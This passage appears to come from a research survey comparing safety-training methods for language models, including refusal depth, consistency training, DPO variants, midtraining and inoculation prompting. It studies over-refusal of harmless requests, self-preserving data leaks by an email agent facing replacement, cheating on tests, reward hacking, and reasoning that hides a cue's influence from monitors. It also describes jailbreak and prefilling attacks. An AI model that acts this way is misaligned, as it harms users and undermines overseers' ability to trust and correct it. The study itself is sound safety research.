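Young (2026) proves in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that a meaning-level target does not avoid the problem, even though the judge reads the whole response. The proof splits the harm of a response into the changes that each token makes to the expected harm. If a response has a 75% chance of being safe before the model writes anything, a 99% chance after the words "I cannot", and a 100% chance by the end, the opening accounts for 24 of the 25 percentage points and the remaining tokens account for one.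 The gradient is zero past the position where the text has settled whether the response will be harmful.

So training with a judge that scores meaning can leave refusals as shallow as training on exact-token targets does. The situations covered in training seem to matter more.

### Training models to recover from a bad start

The repair that Qi and colleagues proposed changes those situations. Each training example contains a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. The loss is

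−log p(r | x, h≤k)

This is still an exact-token target, and only the text before the refusal is new. The resulting response is abrupt and rather incoherent, which is why human writers and the model itself rarely produce anything like it.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 sets of requests, harmful answers and refusals. Half the time the refusal came first, as in an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it followed the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k drawn at random from 1 to 100. They mixed in harmless instructions with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its general abilities. Afterwards, the divergence from the base model was much higher at later tokens of harmful answers, and the model produced less harmful output under all three kinds of attack tested. On a general test of helpfulness, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8%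 to 49.5%. Later work found that the fix was shallower than the researchers had hoped.

### Refusals that follow from reasoning

Another way to spread the change over more of the response is to train on text in which the safety decision comes later. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a set of 16,000 prompts that sound harmful but have a harmless reading. The training responses separate the safe and unsafe readings of a prompt, answer the safe one in detail and explain the concerns about the unsafe one. They trained several base models on a mixture of these examples and general instructions.

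On refusals to 1,000 of the prompts, the divergence between the trained models and their bases stayed high well past the fifth token, and it was higher than for the official chat versions of the same models. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as deeper alignment. That may be right, but the official models had different training data, and the measurement used refusals to prompts that the trained models had learned to answer. A model trained to write something quite different would diverge from its base at many positions in these refusals, whether or not it had become better at refusing harmful requests.

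The behavioural results are more convincing. With general instructions alone, Llama-3-8B fully or partially answered 57.4% of the harmless prompts in the paper's own test. Adding the new examples raised this to 98.8% without lowering scores on the safety tests. On OR-Bench, a separate test of unnecessary refusals, the rate rose from 44.6% to 64.7%. The paper's own test came from the same process as its training data, so the smaller gain on OR-Bench probably better indicates how well the behaviour generalizes.

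*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) adds the comparison with harmless text that *FalseReject* lacks. It uses RL to train models to reason about safety before answering. The divergence stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and very low on general ones, so a general change in writing style can't explain it. The divergence could still come partly from a distinctive way of discussing sensitive requests.

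In *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model first assesses what the user wants, then writes down a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and only then replies. The researchers compared the model before and after RL on the same instructions. The divergence between the two was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then gradually disappeared. This fits Young's result, because the change concentrates around the point where the model settles what kind of reply to give. When Ma and colleagues replaced the decision by hand, the safety of the reply changed, so the low divergence after the decision doesn't mean that training failed to influence the reply.

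### Refusal circuits under three training methods

KL divergence compares only the models' outputs. To study how a network computes a refusal, researchers look for a circuit, the set of components that most affect the refusal. The main components are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLPs, which process each position separately. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a harmful prompt and a harmless one, copies one component's activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the tendency to refuse changes.

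Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 2026) used this method on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They trained each base model in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on responses that reason about safety before deciding, and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). ORPO trains a model to imitate a preferred response and adds a term that makes that response more likely relative to a rejected one. The data came from Hu, Datla and colleagues (*Alignment-Weighted DPO*, 2026), who had concluded from causal interventions that models often reject harmful requests without deep reasoning.

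The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that got past each model's refusals on the StrongREJECT test, and the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that each model refused on XSTest. Lower is better for both.

| Model and test | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmful prompts answered | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama, harmless prompts refused | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
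| Gemma, harmful prompts answered | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma, harmless prompts refused | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen, harmful prompts answered | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen, harmless prompts refused | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

Ordinary SFT did worst of the three methods on both tests in every model. The harmless-prompt figures come from a search for fixed refusal phrases, which is less reliable than the judge used for the harmful prompts. *ALIGNBEAM* typically found gaps of 2 to 22 percentage points between phrase matching and a judge. A model trained on reasoning may refuse in words that aren't on the list, so its low rates could be partly due to missed refusals.

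Nguyen and colleagues also computed a refusal direction for each model, a steering vector found from harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, SFT and ORPO produced directions more similar to each other than to the one from SFT with reasoning. The two kinds of SFT use the same exact-token loss and differ only in the training text, while ORPO changes the loss, so the text seems to have made the larger difference. Part of that difference may arise because a model that has learned to begin with an assessment does not start its response with a refusal.

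The components varied more from model to model. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after ordinary SFT was an attention head that worked against refusal. After SFT with reasoning, it was an MLP that promoted refusal. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both spread the effect fairly evenly over many components. In Qwen, the MLPs dominated under every method.

Patching tests cause within a trained model, because the researcher changes a component and observes the result. It doesn't show that the training method caused one model's circuit to differ from another's, since the training data differed too. The ORPO runs needed rejected responses and used a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the others used 20,000. The ranking of components was also unstable in some models. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the rank correlation was 0.93 for Gemma after SFT with reasoning but only 0.39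 after ORPO. For 18 of 256 harmless prompts, one run of an ORPO model refused and another run of the same model didn't.

The study also left out RL in which a model learns from its own responses, so it leaves open which circuits a full meaning-level target would produce. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that finding a localized refusal component does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top of the model. A model may have other safe behaviours that don't depend on that component.

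### Harmless phrases that trigger refusals

Over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, suggests that models can also learn a shallow rule about the prompt. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out that most of the wording in a harmful request is harmless. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains "Can you help me" and "create a video". A model trained to refuse this request may also learn to associate those phrases, which the paper calls refusal triggers, with refusing.

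To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harmful part. For instance, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They also wrote three looser versions, then trained a Llama 3 model that had rarely refused requests before. The table shows how often it refused these harmless requests.

| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Refusals mixed with ordinary instructions |
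|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Some details dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Only the general idea kept | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

In the mixed training, refusals became less common as the requests moved further from the harmful originals, as the explanation predicts. Training on refusals alone made the model refuse nearly everything, so that column provides little evidence about specific phrases. The repair with bad openings didn't prevent over-refusal either. After a version of that training, mixed with ordinary instructions, Llama 2 refused 66.9% of the requests with the harmful part removed, up from 22.2%.

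The researchers also found that the harmless requests a model refused had activations closer to the triggers' than the requests it answered did. This is only a correlation, since a shared topic or tone could cause both the similarity and the refusals. Changing the training data gives a better test. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers and paired with helpful answers. Refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 95.8% to 1.0%, and refusals on a hard over-refusal test fell from 99.9% to 59.2%. On one set of harmful requests, however, the share that the model failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

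Sensitive vocabulary can also make models refuse legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations in which people defending computer systems in an authorized competition asked models for help. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them. The paper suggests that the models match keywords, although refusal rates alone can't show the mechanism inside them.

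RL with a reward for safety can produce the same kind of shortcut. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, followed a reasoning model through training. In the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly and the model's refusals came to depend on the formatting around the prompt. From step 40 to step 100, that dependence weakened but over-refusal kept rising, which the researchers attribute to sensitive words. After that, the reward was close to its maximum, which left very little gradient for the model to learn from. Their remedy includes penalizing the model for refusing harmless prompts that contain the same sensitive words, and training it to rely less on formatting when it decides whether to refuse. It reduced over-refusal by more than 58%.

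## Safety training compared: fixed responses, matched activations and preference pairs

A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse, such as an instruction to play a character who never says no. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's mistaken view, for example by choosing a wrong answer because the user prefers it. In both cases the model often behaves well when the same request is put plainly, so a developer can use that behaviour as the target.

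Consistency training teaches a model to treat a prompt with a misleading cue as it would treat the same prompt without the cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares a version that copies text with a version that copies activations. Both versions used the same pairs of prompts and the same starting models, so the comparison is better controlled than most in the field.

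### Copying the clean response or the clean activations

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, is SFT on text that the model wrote itself. It has four steps:

1. Take a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice arithmetic question.
2. Sample a response y from the model as it stands before training.
3. Add a cue to make a wrapped prompt, for instance a sentence in which the user favours a wrong option.
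4. Train the model to produce y after the wrapped prompt, by minimizing −log p(y | wrapped prompt).

This is an exact-token target, even though the developer doesn't write y or say what a good answer looks like.

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, uses no response at all. It runs the model on both prompts and minimizes

E[‖h(wrapped; t, l) − h₀(clean; t, l)‖²]

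Here h is the list of activations at token position t and layer l under the current weights, and h₀ is the same list under the weights before training. The average runs over all layers and the tokens that the two prompts share at their ends. This shared ending includes the whole question if the cue comes before the question, but may include only the closing formatting if a jailbreak adds text at the end. The clean activations stay fixed, so training can only move the wrapped prompt's activations towards them. The researchers first tried training on all token positions, but the model's behaviour diverged.

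The researchers had some evidence in advance that matching activations would help. When they overwrote the wrapped prompt's activations in Gemma 2 2B with those from the clean prompt, without any training, the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer rose from 49% to 86%. Overwriting the activations at a single middle layer raised it only to 65%, so they applied the ACT loss to every layer.

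### Results on sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues tested four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with step-by-step reasoning turned off for Gemini. They included two baselines that don't count as consistency training. The first, "stale" SFT, used good responses from an older model. The second, DPO, used pairs in which the model's response to the clean prompt was preferred and its response to the wrapped prompt was rejected.

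For sycophancy, they trained on three sets of questions and tested on a fourth, MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested.

| Model | Untrained | Stale SFT | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.8 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
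| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 73.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

BCT and ACT roughly tied on the Gemma models. On Gemini, which was already fairly resistant, only BCT clearly helped. ACT's gain was within the margin of error, and the model's accuracy on unmodified questions fell from 90.3% to 87.8% after ACT.

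For jailbreaks, the researchers kept only training examples in which the model refused the clean request and answered the wrapped one, leaving 830 to 1,330 per model. They then measured how often jailbreaks succeeded on two sets of harmful requests, and how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
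|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 93.8 |
| Stale SFT | 12.6 | 85.1 |
| DPO | 5.8 | 73.8 |
| ACT | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| BCT | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6 | 75.7 |

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Its figures depend partly on which run the researchers selected, since other settings gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal. The tests of harmless requests contained only 86 and 105 prompts, so the second column is much less precise than the first. The experiments also left out the harmless examples that developers normally mix in to limit over-refusal.

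ACT's weakness against jailbreaks varied a lot between models. On Gemma 2 27B, it cut the rate of successful jailbreaks on one test from 71.3% to 13.5%, compared with 3.5% for BCT, and the model answered harmless requests slightly more often than before. On Gemma 3 4B, it cut the rate only from 88.8% to 72.4%.

The model could be trained to have consistent activations, but ACT did not clearly beat BCT. The researchers had expected either that this training would be too hard or that ACT would clearly do better, because it constrains the model's computation more directly. Combining the two losses didn't help either, perhaps because ACT worked best with a very small weight, so BCT's gradient dominated.

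### Each loss leaves the other almost untouched

BCT and ACT seem to reach different solutions, since training on one loss did not substantially lower the other. When Irpan and colleagues ran sycophancy training on Gemma 3 4B, the distance between clean and wrapped activations rose under BCT, and the cross-entropy loss on the clean responses hardly fell under ACT.

A model can learn to ignore a cue without becoming more likely to use the exact wording of the clean response, which makes the result under ACT less surprising. After jailbreak training with ACT, Gemini refused in more varied ways than after BCT. It explained more and sometimes stayed in character while withholding the information.

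The rise in activation distance under BCT suggests that the model did not learn to ignore the cue. It may instead have learned to detect the cue and compensate for it, which would produce the clean response from a different internal state.

Later work supports the idea of two distinct solutions. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two methods, one that matches activations inside the MLPs and one that matches which tokens the attention heads attend to. In Gemma 3 4B, ACT and the two new methods shifted a middle layer's activations in similar directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. BCT's direction had a similarity near zero to theirs. But blocking the shift in the middle layers removed nearly all the effect of all four methods, so BCT doesn't work only at the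 model's output.

### Are activations a fair stand-in for meaning?

Like a meaning-level target, ACT does not prescribe any wording. But it also resembles an exact-token target, because it requires one specific internal state. The squared distance counts every difference between two sets of activations, whether or not it affects the behaviour. *Steering at the Source* (2026) points out that the residual stream, the running total of activations that ACT matches, mixes information about knowledge, space, time and truthfulness.

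A wrapped prompt also contains information that the clean one lacks. If the user writes "I think it's A", a good reply might be "You suggested A, but the answer is B". ACT's target is stricter than the right behaviour requires, because a model whose activations perfectly matched the clean prompt's at every position it reads from would lack the information it needs to write that reply.

Matching activations also constrains the model less, because the loss stops where the response begins. Gautam and colleagues tested failures that appear during the response or build up over a conversation. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as an enthusiastic agreement to help. Those words come after the prompt and can't change its activations, so a loss on those activations has almost nothing to correct. BCT eliminated the extra compliance caused by the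 attack. In another test, users rejected every answer from Gemma 3 27B for 20 turns, which tends to make the model write as if distressed. BCT nearly eliminated the distressed writing, while all three activation methods made it worse.

In the same study, ACT reduced the influence of cues in the prompt more than BCT did. The researchers measured how much more often a model chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it. Averaged over five models, ACT left 4% of the original effect on held-out questions and BCT left 78%. These BCT runs were weak, however, so the result may not break the earlier tie. On Gemma 3 4B they barely changed the effect (0.436 to 0.418), whereas Irpan and colleagues had made good progress with BCT on the same model. Average attack success on one set of harmful requests also barely changed in these runs, from 35% before training to 36% after.

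The advantage shrank on an Anthropic sycophancy test with a different format, where a score of 50% means no sycophancy. The models started at 90%, and ACT lowered this only to 80% and BCT to 78%, so a model that has learned to ignore one form of cue may still follow another. The largest single improvement was BCT's on Gemma 3 27B, from 92% to 46%.

### Did BCT work because the model wrote its own targets?

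The model being trained generates BCT's target texts, so they match its style, and training on them doesn't lead it to imitate a weaker model. The stale-data baseline tests whether this matters.

Using stale responses seemed to matter a lot for sycophancy, where they came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. Training Gemini on them cut its accuracy on unmodified questions from 90.3% to 66.4%, while BCT left it at 89.1%. On jailbreaks, where the stale responses came from the previous Gemma or Gemini generation, the results were mixed. On Gemma 3 4B, jailbreaks succeeded on 3.9% of one test's prompts after training on stale responses, compared with 33.7% after BCT. On Gemini, stale responses stopped fewer jailbreaks than BCT, but the model answered more harmless requests.

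A model's own text therefore isn't necessary for learning to refuse. Its main benefit may be avoiding the damage that much worse text would do. These experiments can't fully separate the effect of authorship from that of quality, because the older models' responses differed in both. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) comes closer, using methods other than BCT. In a small Llama model trained to cheat on tasks, replacing some of the training responses with ones from the original instruction-tuned model of the same size reduced cheating further. Replacements from a model almost nine times larger made the training less effective, so better text from a different source isn't always better training data.

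The DPO baseline shows that using the model's own text isn't sufficient either. DPO's preferred responses came from the same source as BCT's targets, but DPO also trained the model against the rejected responses. On Gemini, DPO worked about as well as BCT against jailbreaks but made the model more sycophantic than it was without training. The share of questions on which the model avoided the user's answer fell from 86% to 73%. On Gemma 2 2B, however, DPO beat every other method on sycophancy.

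There is also a difference between text the model wrote before training and text it writes as it learns. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had the model respond to the wrapped prompt afresh at every step. A frozen copy of the model, which saw the clean prompt, then assigned a probability to each token of that response. Training lowered

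log p(token | wrapped prompt) − log p₀(token | clean prompt)

averaged over the model's own responses, where p₀ is the frozen copy's probability and both models also see the earlier tokens of the response. This average is a KL divergence. Any response that would have been natural without the cue can do well, so the target is wider than BCT's single text, although it still depends on wording.

Across three models, the new method reduced the rate of choosing the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT reduced it to 11.2%. BCT on sycophancy data lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three tests of general ability by between 15 and 35 percentage points, while the new method kept them within about 7 points of where they started. The researchers then trained an attacker specifically against each defended model. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the attacker beat BCT, but in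 every version BCT did worse on average than the new method. These results are fairly good evidence that fixed responses limit BCT even when the model wrote them, but they don't show how much of the gain came from fresh samples and how much from accepting more wordings.

### Matching how often a behaviour occurs

A meaning-level version of consistency training would ignore wording altogether. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, built one with RL. They sampled 128 responses to each clean prompt and 128 to its wrapped version, and counted how often the model chose the answer that the cue suggested. Each response to the wrapped prompt then received the reward

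−(p − p_clean)(T − p)

where p and p_clean are the two rates, and T is 1 if the response chose the suggested answer and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the model chooses that answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% of the time without it. A response that follows the cue scores −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't scores 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. When the rates are equal, every response scores zero.

Imran and colleagues compared BCT and rate matching by training two models on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and testing them on that cue and five others. BCT worked better on the cue used in training. On the other five, the two methods did equally well with Llama 3.1 8B. With gpt-oss-20b, only rate matching reduced the cues' average effect, because BCT made the model more likely to stick to a wrong answer the researchers had planted earlier in the conversation.

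More worryingly, when a cue had changed the answer, both models mentioned it much less often after BCT, including when the cue was absent from training. Responses to clean prompts never mention the cue, so training a model to copy them discourages any mention of it. The model can learn to omit an influence that it hasn't learned to resist, which makes its reasoning less useful for monitoring. Rate matching mostly avoided this, though gpt-oss-20b did mention the training cue less often.

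As in other comparisons of SFT with RL, the meaning-level reward may not account for all of the difference in results. Rate matching also needs far more computation per prompt, although it worked with 64 prompts, while BCT needed about 2,000.

### When the clean behaviour is bad

All of these methods assume that the model behaves well without the cue. Africa and Mani tested what happens when it doesn't, using models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. ACT reduced cheating on tasks by 55 percentage points and BCT by 49. But ACT raised sycophancy by 19 points and BCT by 10, though BCT's increase varied too much across runs to be statistically significant. The sycophantic models already agreed with users on many of the clean prompts, so their own responses contained the fault that training was meant to remove. Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem on jailbreaks by discarding prompts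 that the model didn't refuse in clean form.

Consistency training on one problem can also make a model worse at another. When Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B's responses calm under repeated rejection, the model's rate of answering harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that it had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to requests for dangerous instructions. BCT on jailbreaks transferred better, cutting the effect of sycophantic cues by more than half.

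### Preference pairs and the DOOR method

DPO's mixed record may have something to do with its loss. For a harmful request x, a refusal r and a harmful answer h, the loss is

−log σ(β log [p(r|x)/p₀(r|x)] − β log [p(h|x)/p₀(h|x)])

where p₀ is the probability before training and β sets how strongly the gap between the two responses matters. Only that gap counts. Suppose both responses start with probability 0.2, and training lowers the refusal to 0.1 and the harmful answer to 0.001. With β at 0.5, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10 even though the refusal is now half as likely. The remaining probability has gone to other responses, which may or may not be safe.

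Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that this makes DPO poorly suited to refusals, since its push towards the refusal fades once the gap is large. Their alternative, DOOR, separates the two aims:

−log p(r | x, h<k) − (2/β) log σ(−β log [p(h|x)/p₀(h|x)])

The cross-entropy part trains the model to refuse after the opening tokens of a harmful answer, as Qi and colleagues proposed to fix shallow safety alignment. It keeps raising the refusal's probability no matter how unlikely the harmful answer has become. The negative preference optimization part makes the harmful answer less probable than it was before training.

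A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing. The weight of each refusal token is (p_safe/p₀)^(1/τ), where p_safe is the token's probability in a model that has already had safety training, such as one trained with DPO, and p₀ is its probability in the original model. The researchers set τ to 5. If "cannot" has a probability of 0.6 in the safer model and 0.02 in the original, its weight is about 2. A token with the same probability in both models has a weight of 1. W-DOOR still trains the model to produce exact tokens.

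The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B. GCG searches for a string that makes the model comply when added to a request, and AutoDAN searches for a readable prompt that does the same. The requests used for these two attacks came from a different collection than the training data. A multi-turn attack works up to the harmful request over a conversation.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
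|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 |
| SFT with harmful openings | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 |
| Circuit breakers | 33.8 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.3 |

DOOR also outperformed SFT on the unfamiliar requests, which suggests that reducing the probability of harmful answers helps beyond training on refusals. Token weighting brought little further improvement against GCG and AutoDAN. It helped more against multi-turn attacks on Gemma-2-2B, the other model tested, where the attack success rate was 34.7% with W-DOOR and 52.5% with DOOR. Llama refused 44.0% of harmless prompts after W-DOOR training, slightly more than the original model's 40.9%.

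Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, push a model's activations away from the states that lead to harmful text, whereas ACT pulls them towards the activations for a clean prompt. Circuit breakers did best on three of the four attacks, so ACT's poor results on jailbreaks don't mean that training on activations is bad for safety in general. The difference in method may not explain the whole gap, however, because Zhao and colleagues used a published circuit-breaker model that had its own training data. Circuit breakers were much weaker against prefilling, the attack that most closely resembles DOOR's training examples.

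## When the same training text teaches different behaviour

The SFT loss, −log p(y|x), depends on the response y, the prompt x and the weights the model had when training began. Several experiments test whether exact-token training teaches a model only to produce the tokens in y. If it did, two models trained on the same responses would learn the same thing. The experiments keep the responses fixed, or nearly so, and change either the prompt or what the model learned beforehand.

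### The same examples after different documents

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) changed the text a model was trained on before fine-tuning. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. Model spec midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, and trains the model to predict synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

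Their first experiment used conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. An assistant might have these preferences because it values affordable things or because it favours American culture. The researchers wrote a spec for each explanation, trained a separate Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, and then fine-tuned both models on the same cheese conversations. The model trained on the affordability spec came to prefer affordable options in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The other model endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly, so the cheese conversations strengthened values that weren't mentioned in them.

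The second experiment was closer to a real safety problem. In it, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data. The fine-tuning examples were simple one-turn conversations, so the test was quite unlike the training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues later retested the released models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). The table gives the percentage of tests in which the model misbehaved.

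| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, Li | Qwen2.5-32B, Baines | Qwen3-32B, Li | Qwen3-32B, Baines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| SFT on responses with reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then the same SFT | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

The benefit is large and robust for Qwen2.5, but much smaller for Qwen3 in the second set of measurements. When Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data to 80,000 examples, SFT with reasoning caught up on Qwen3, and both methods were close to zero. Either enough fine-tuning makes the documents unnecessary, or the test had become too easy to show a difference.

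The content of the spec mattered too. Models sometimes reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify harmful actions. Explaining the reasons for each rule lowered the rate at which Qwen2.5 did this from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of about the same total length lowered it to 12%.

### How easily later training overrides the documents

Baines and colleagues tested midtraining in an invented world where the model assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one model on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned both on the same 8,192 examples, in which the crew the charter required was always the cheapest. They tested versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on cases where the charter required a more expensive crew. The first model followed the charter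 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This replicates the cheese result at a larger scale.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time, even though the documents had contained 190 million tokens. The other 98% of the examples fit either motive, so nothing in the fine-tuning data favoured the original motive over the new one. Real fine-tuning data would probably contain evidence for both motives, so the effect may be less fragile than this result suggests. But when Baines and colleagues tried a mixture with 10% of examples favouring each motive, both midtrained motives still weakened.

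Documents also helped less with rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in the documents but not in the examples. Midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following these two rules from 19% to 53%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules in general terms instead of giving worked cases.

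In one comparison, they trained Gemma 4 26B on the same ambiguous assignments, either as SFT examples or as an RL task that rewarded choosing the right crew. Without step-by-step reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after SFT but by only 8 after RL. Here the exact-token target brought out the intended motive better than the reward for a correct answer. This was one model in one artificial task, with few repeated runs, so it is weak evidence about the two kinds of target in general.

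OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives a more negative result. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AI systems that behave well, and another copy on ones about systems that behave badly. After further training in reasoning, the two copies still differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but not consistently in realistic conversations or agent tasks. However, these documents didn't discuss the model's own spec, and the researchers didn't follow them with fine-tuning on good behaviour. Li and colleagues found that most of the effect came from combining documents with examples, so the two results are compatible.

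### The same responses after a different prompt

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but keeps the responses. When the responses show behaviour the developer doesn't want, the developer adds an instruction that asks for that behaviour, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Training on pairs (x, y) becomes training on (x′, y). Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method at about the same time, in papers that share the title *Inoculation Prompting*. BCT also changes the prompts and keeps the responses, but its responses show the behaviour the developer wants.

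Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. They used the same target tokens in every run but varied the prompts. Ordinary SFT taught the model both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English and still often used capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

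Wichers and colleagues studied a more harmful habit by training Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that passed the one test shown in the prompt by hard-coding its answer. The model learned less of this cheating when the training prompts included an instruction to write code that works only on that test. Two of the four instructions they tried left the model doing better than before training, even though every training example contained cheating. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the improvement didn't come simply from using different prompts in training and testing.

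A simple explanation is that the cross-entropy gradient pushes less on tokens that are already probable. Suppose a Spanish first word has probability 0.02 after an ordinary prompt and 0.95 after "You always speak in Spanish". The push towards Spanish is proportional to 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 in the first case and 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 in the second. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions generally worked better as inoculation when they drew out more of the bad behaviour before training. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, the Qwen 2 cheating experiment, some instructions worked even though none drew out any cheating beforehand, so the explanation is incomplete.

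Another possibility is that the model learns the behaviour but ties it to the instruction. *Countdown-Code* (2026) applied inoculation prompting to RL on arithmetic puzzles that a model could solve by tampering with the test. Two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the training prompt and almost never without the added instruction, so they had clearly learned to cheat. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts, including ones that didn't ask for the behaviour, could bring back what inoculation had suppressed. Both mechanisms may operate, but a developer who relies on tying the behaviour to an instruction has a model that can still misbehave when given the wrong prompt.

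Inoculation prompting is also sensitive to wording. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well against sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

Recontextualization carries the idea over to RL. The model samples a response y to the ordinary prompt x, and training then updates the model as if the prompt had been x′. With a reward J, the update is

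J(x, y) ∇log p(y|x′), with y drawn from p(·|x)

An instruction to cheat therefore never affects what the model samples, so it can't make the model discover cheating sooner, as it can with ordinary inoculation in RL. However, the update is no longer the exact gradient of the average reward, because that gradient requires the same prompt for sampling and for the update. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) introduced recontextualization and, according to Tan and colleagues, found that it can reduce the exploitation of flawed rewards.

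### Broad misbehaviour from narrow examples

The training responses in the inoculation experiments contained the unwanted behaviour, but Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also learn bad behaviour that is absent from its training responses. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without mentioning its flaws. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. This misbehaviour was much less common when the training prompts gave an educational reason for wanting insecure code, so the context of the code affected what the model learned from it. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a form of inoculation.

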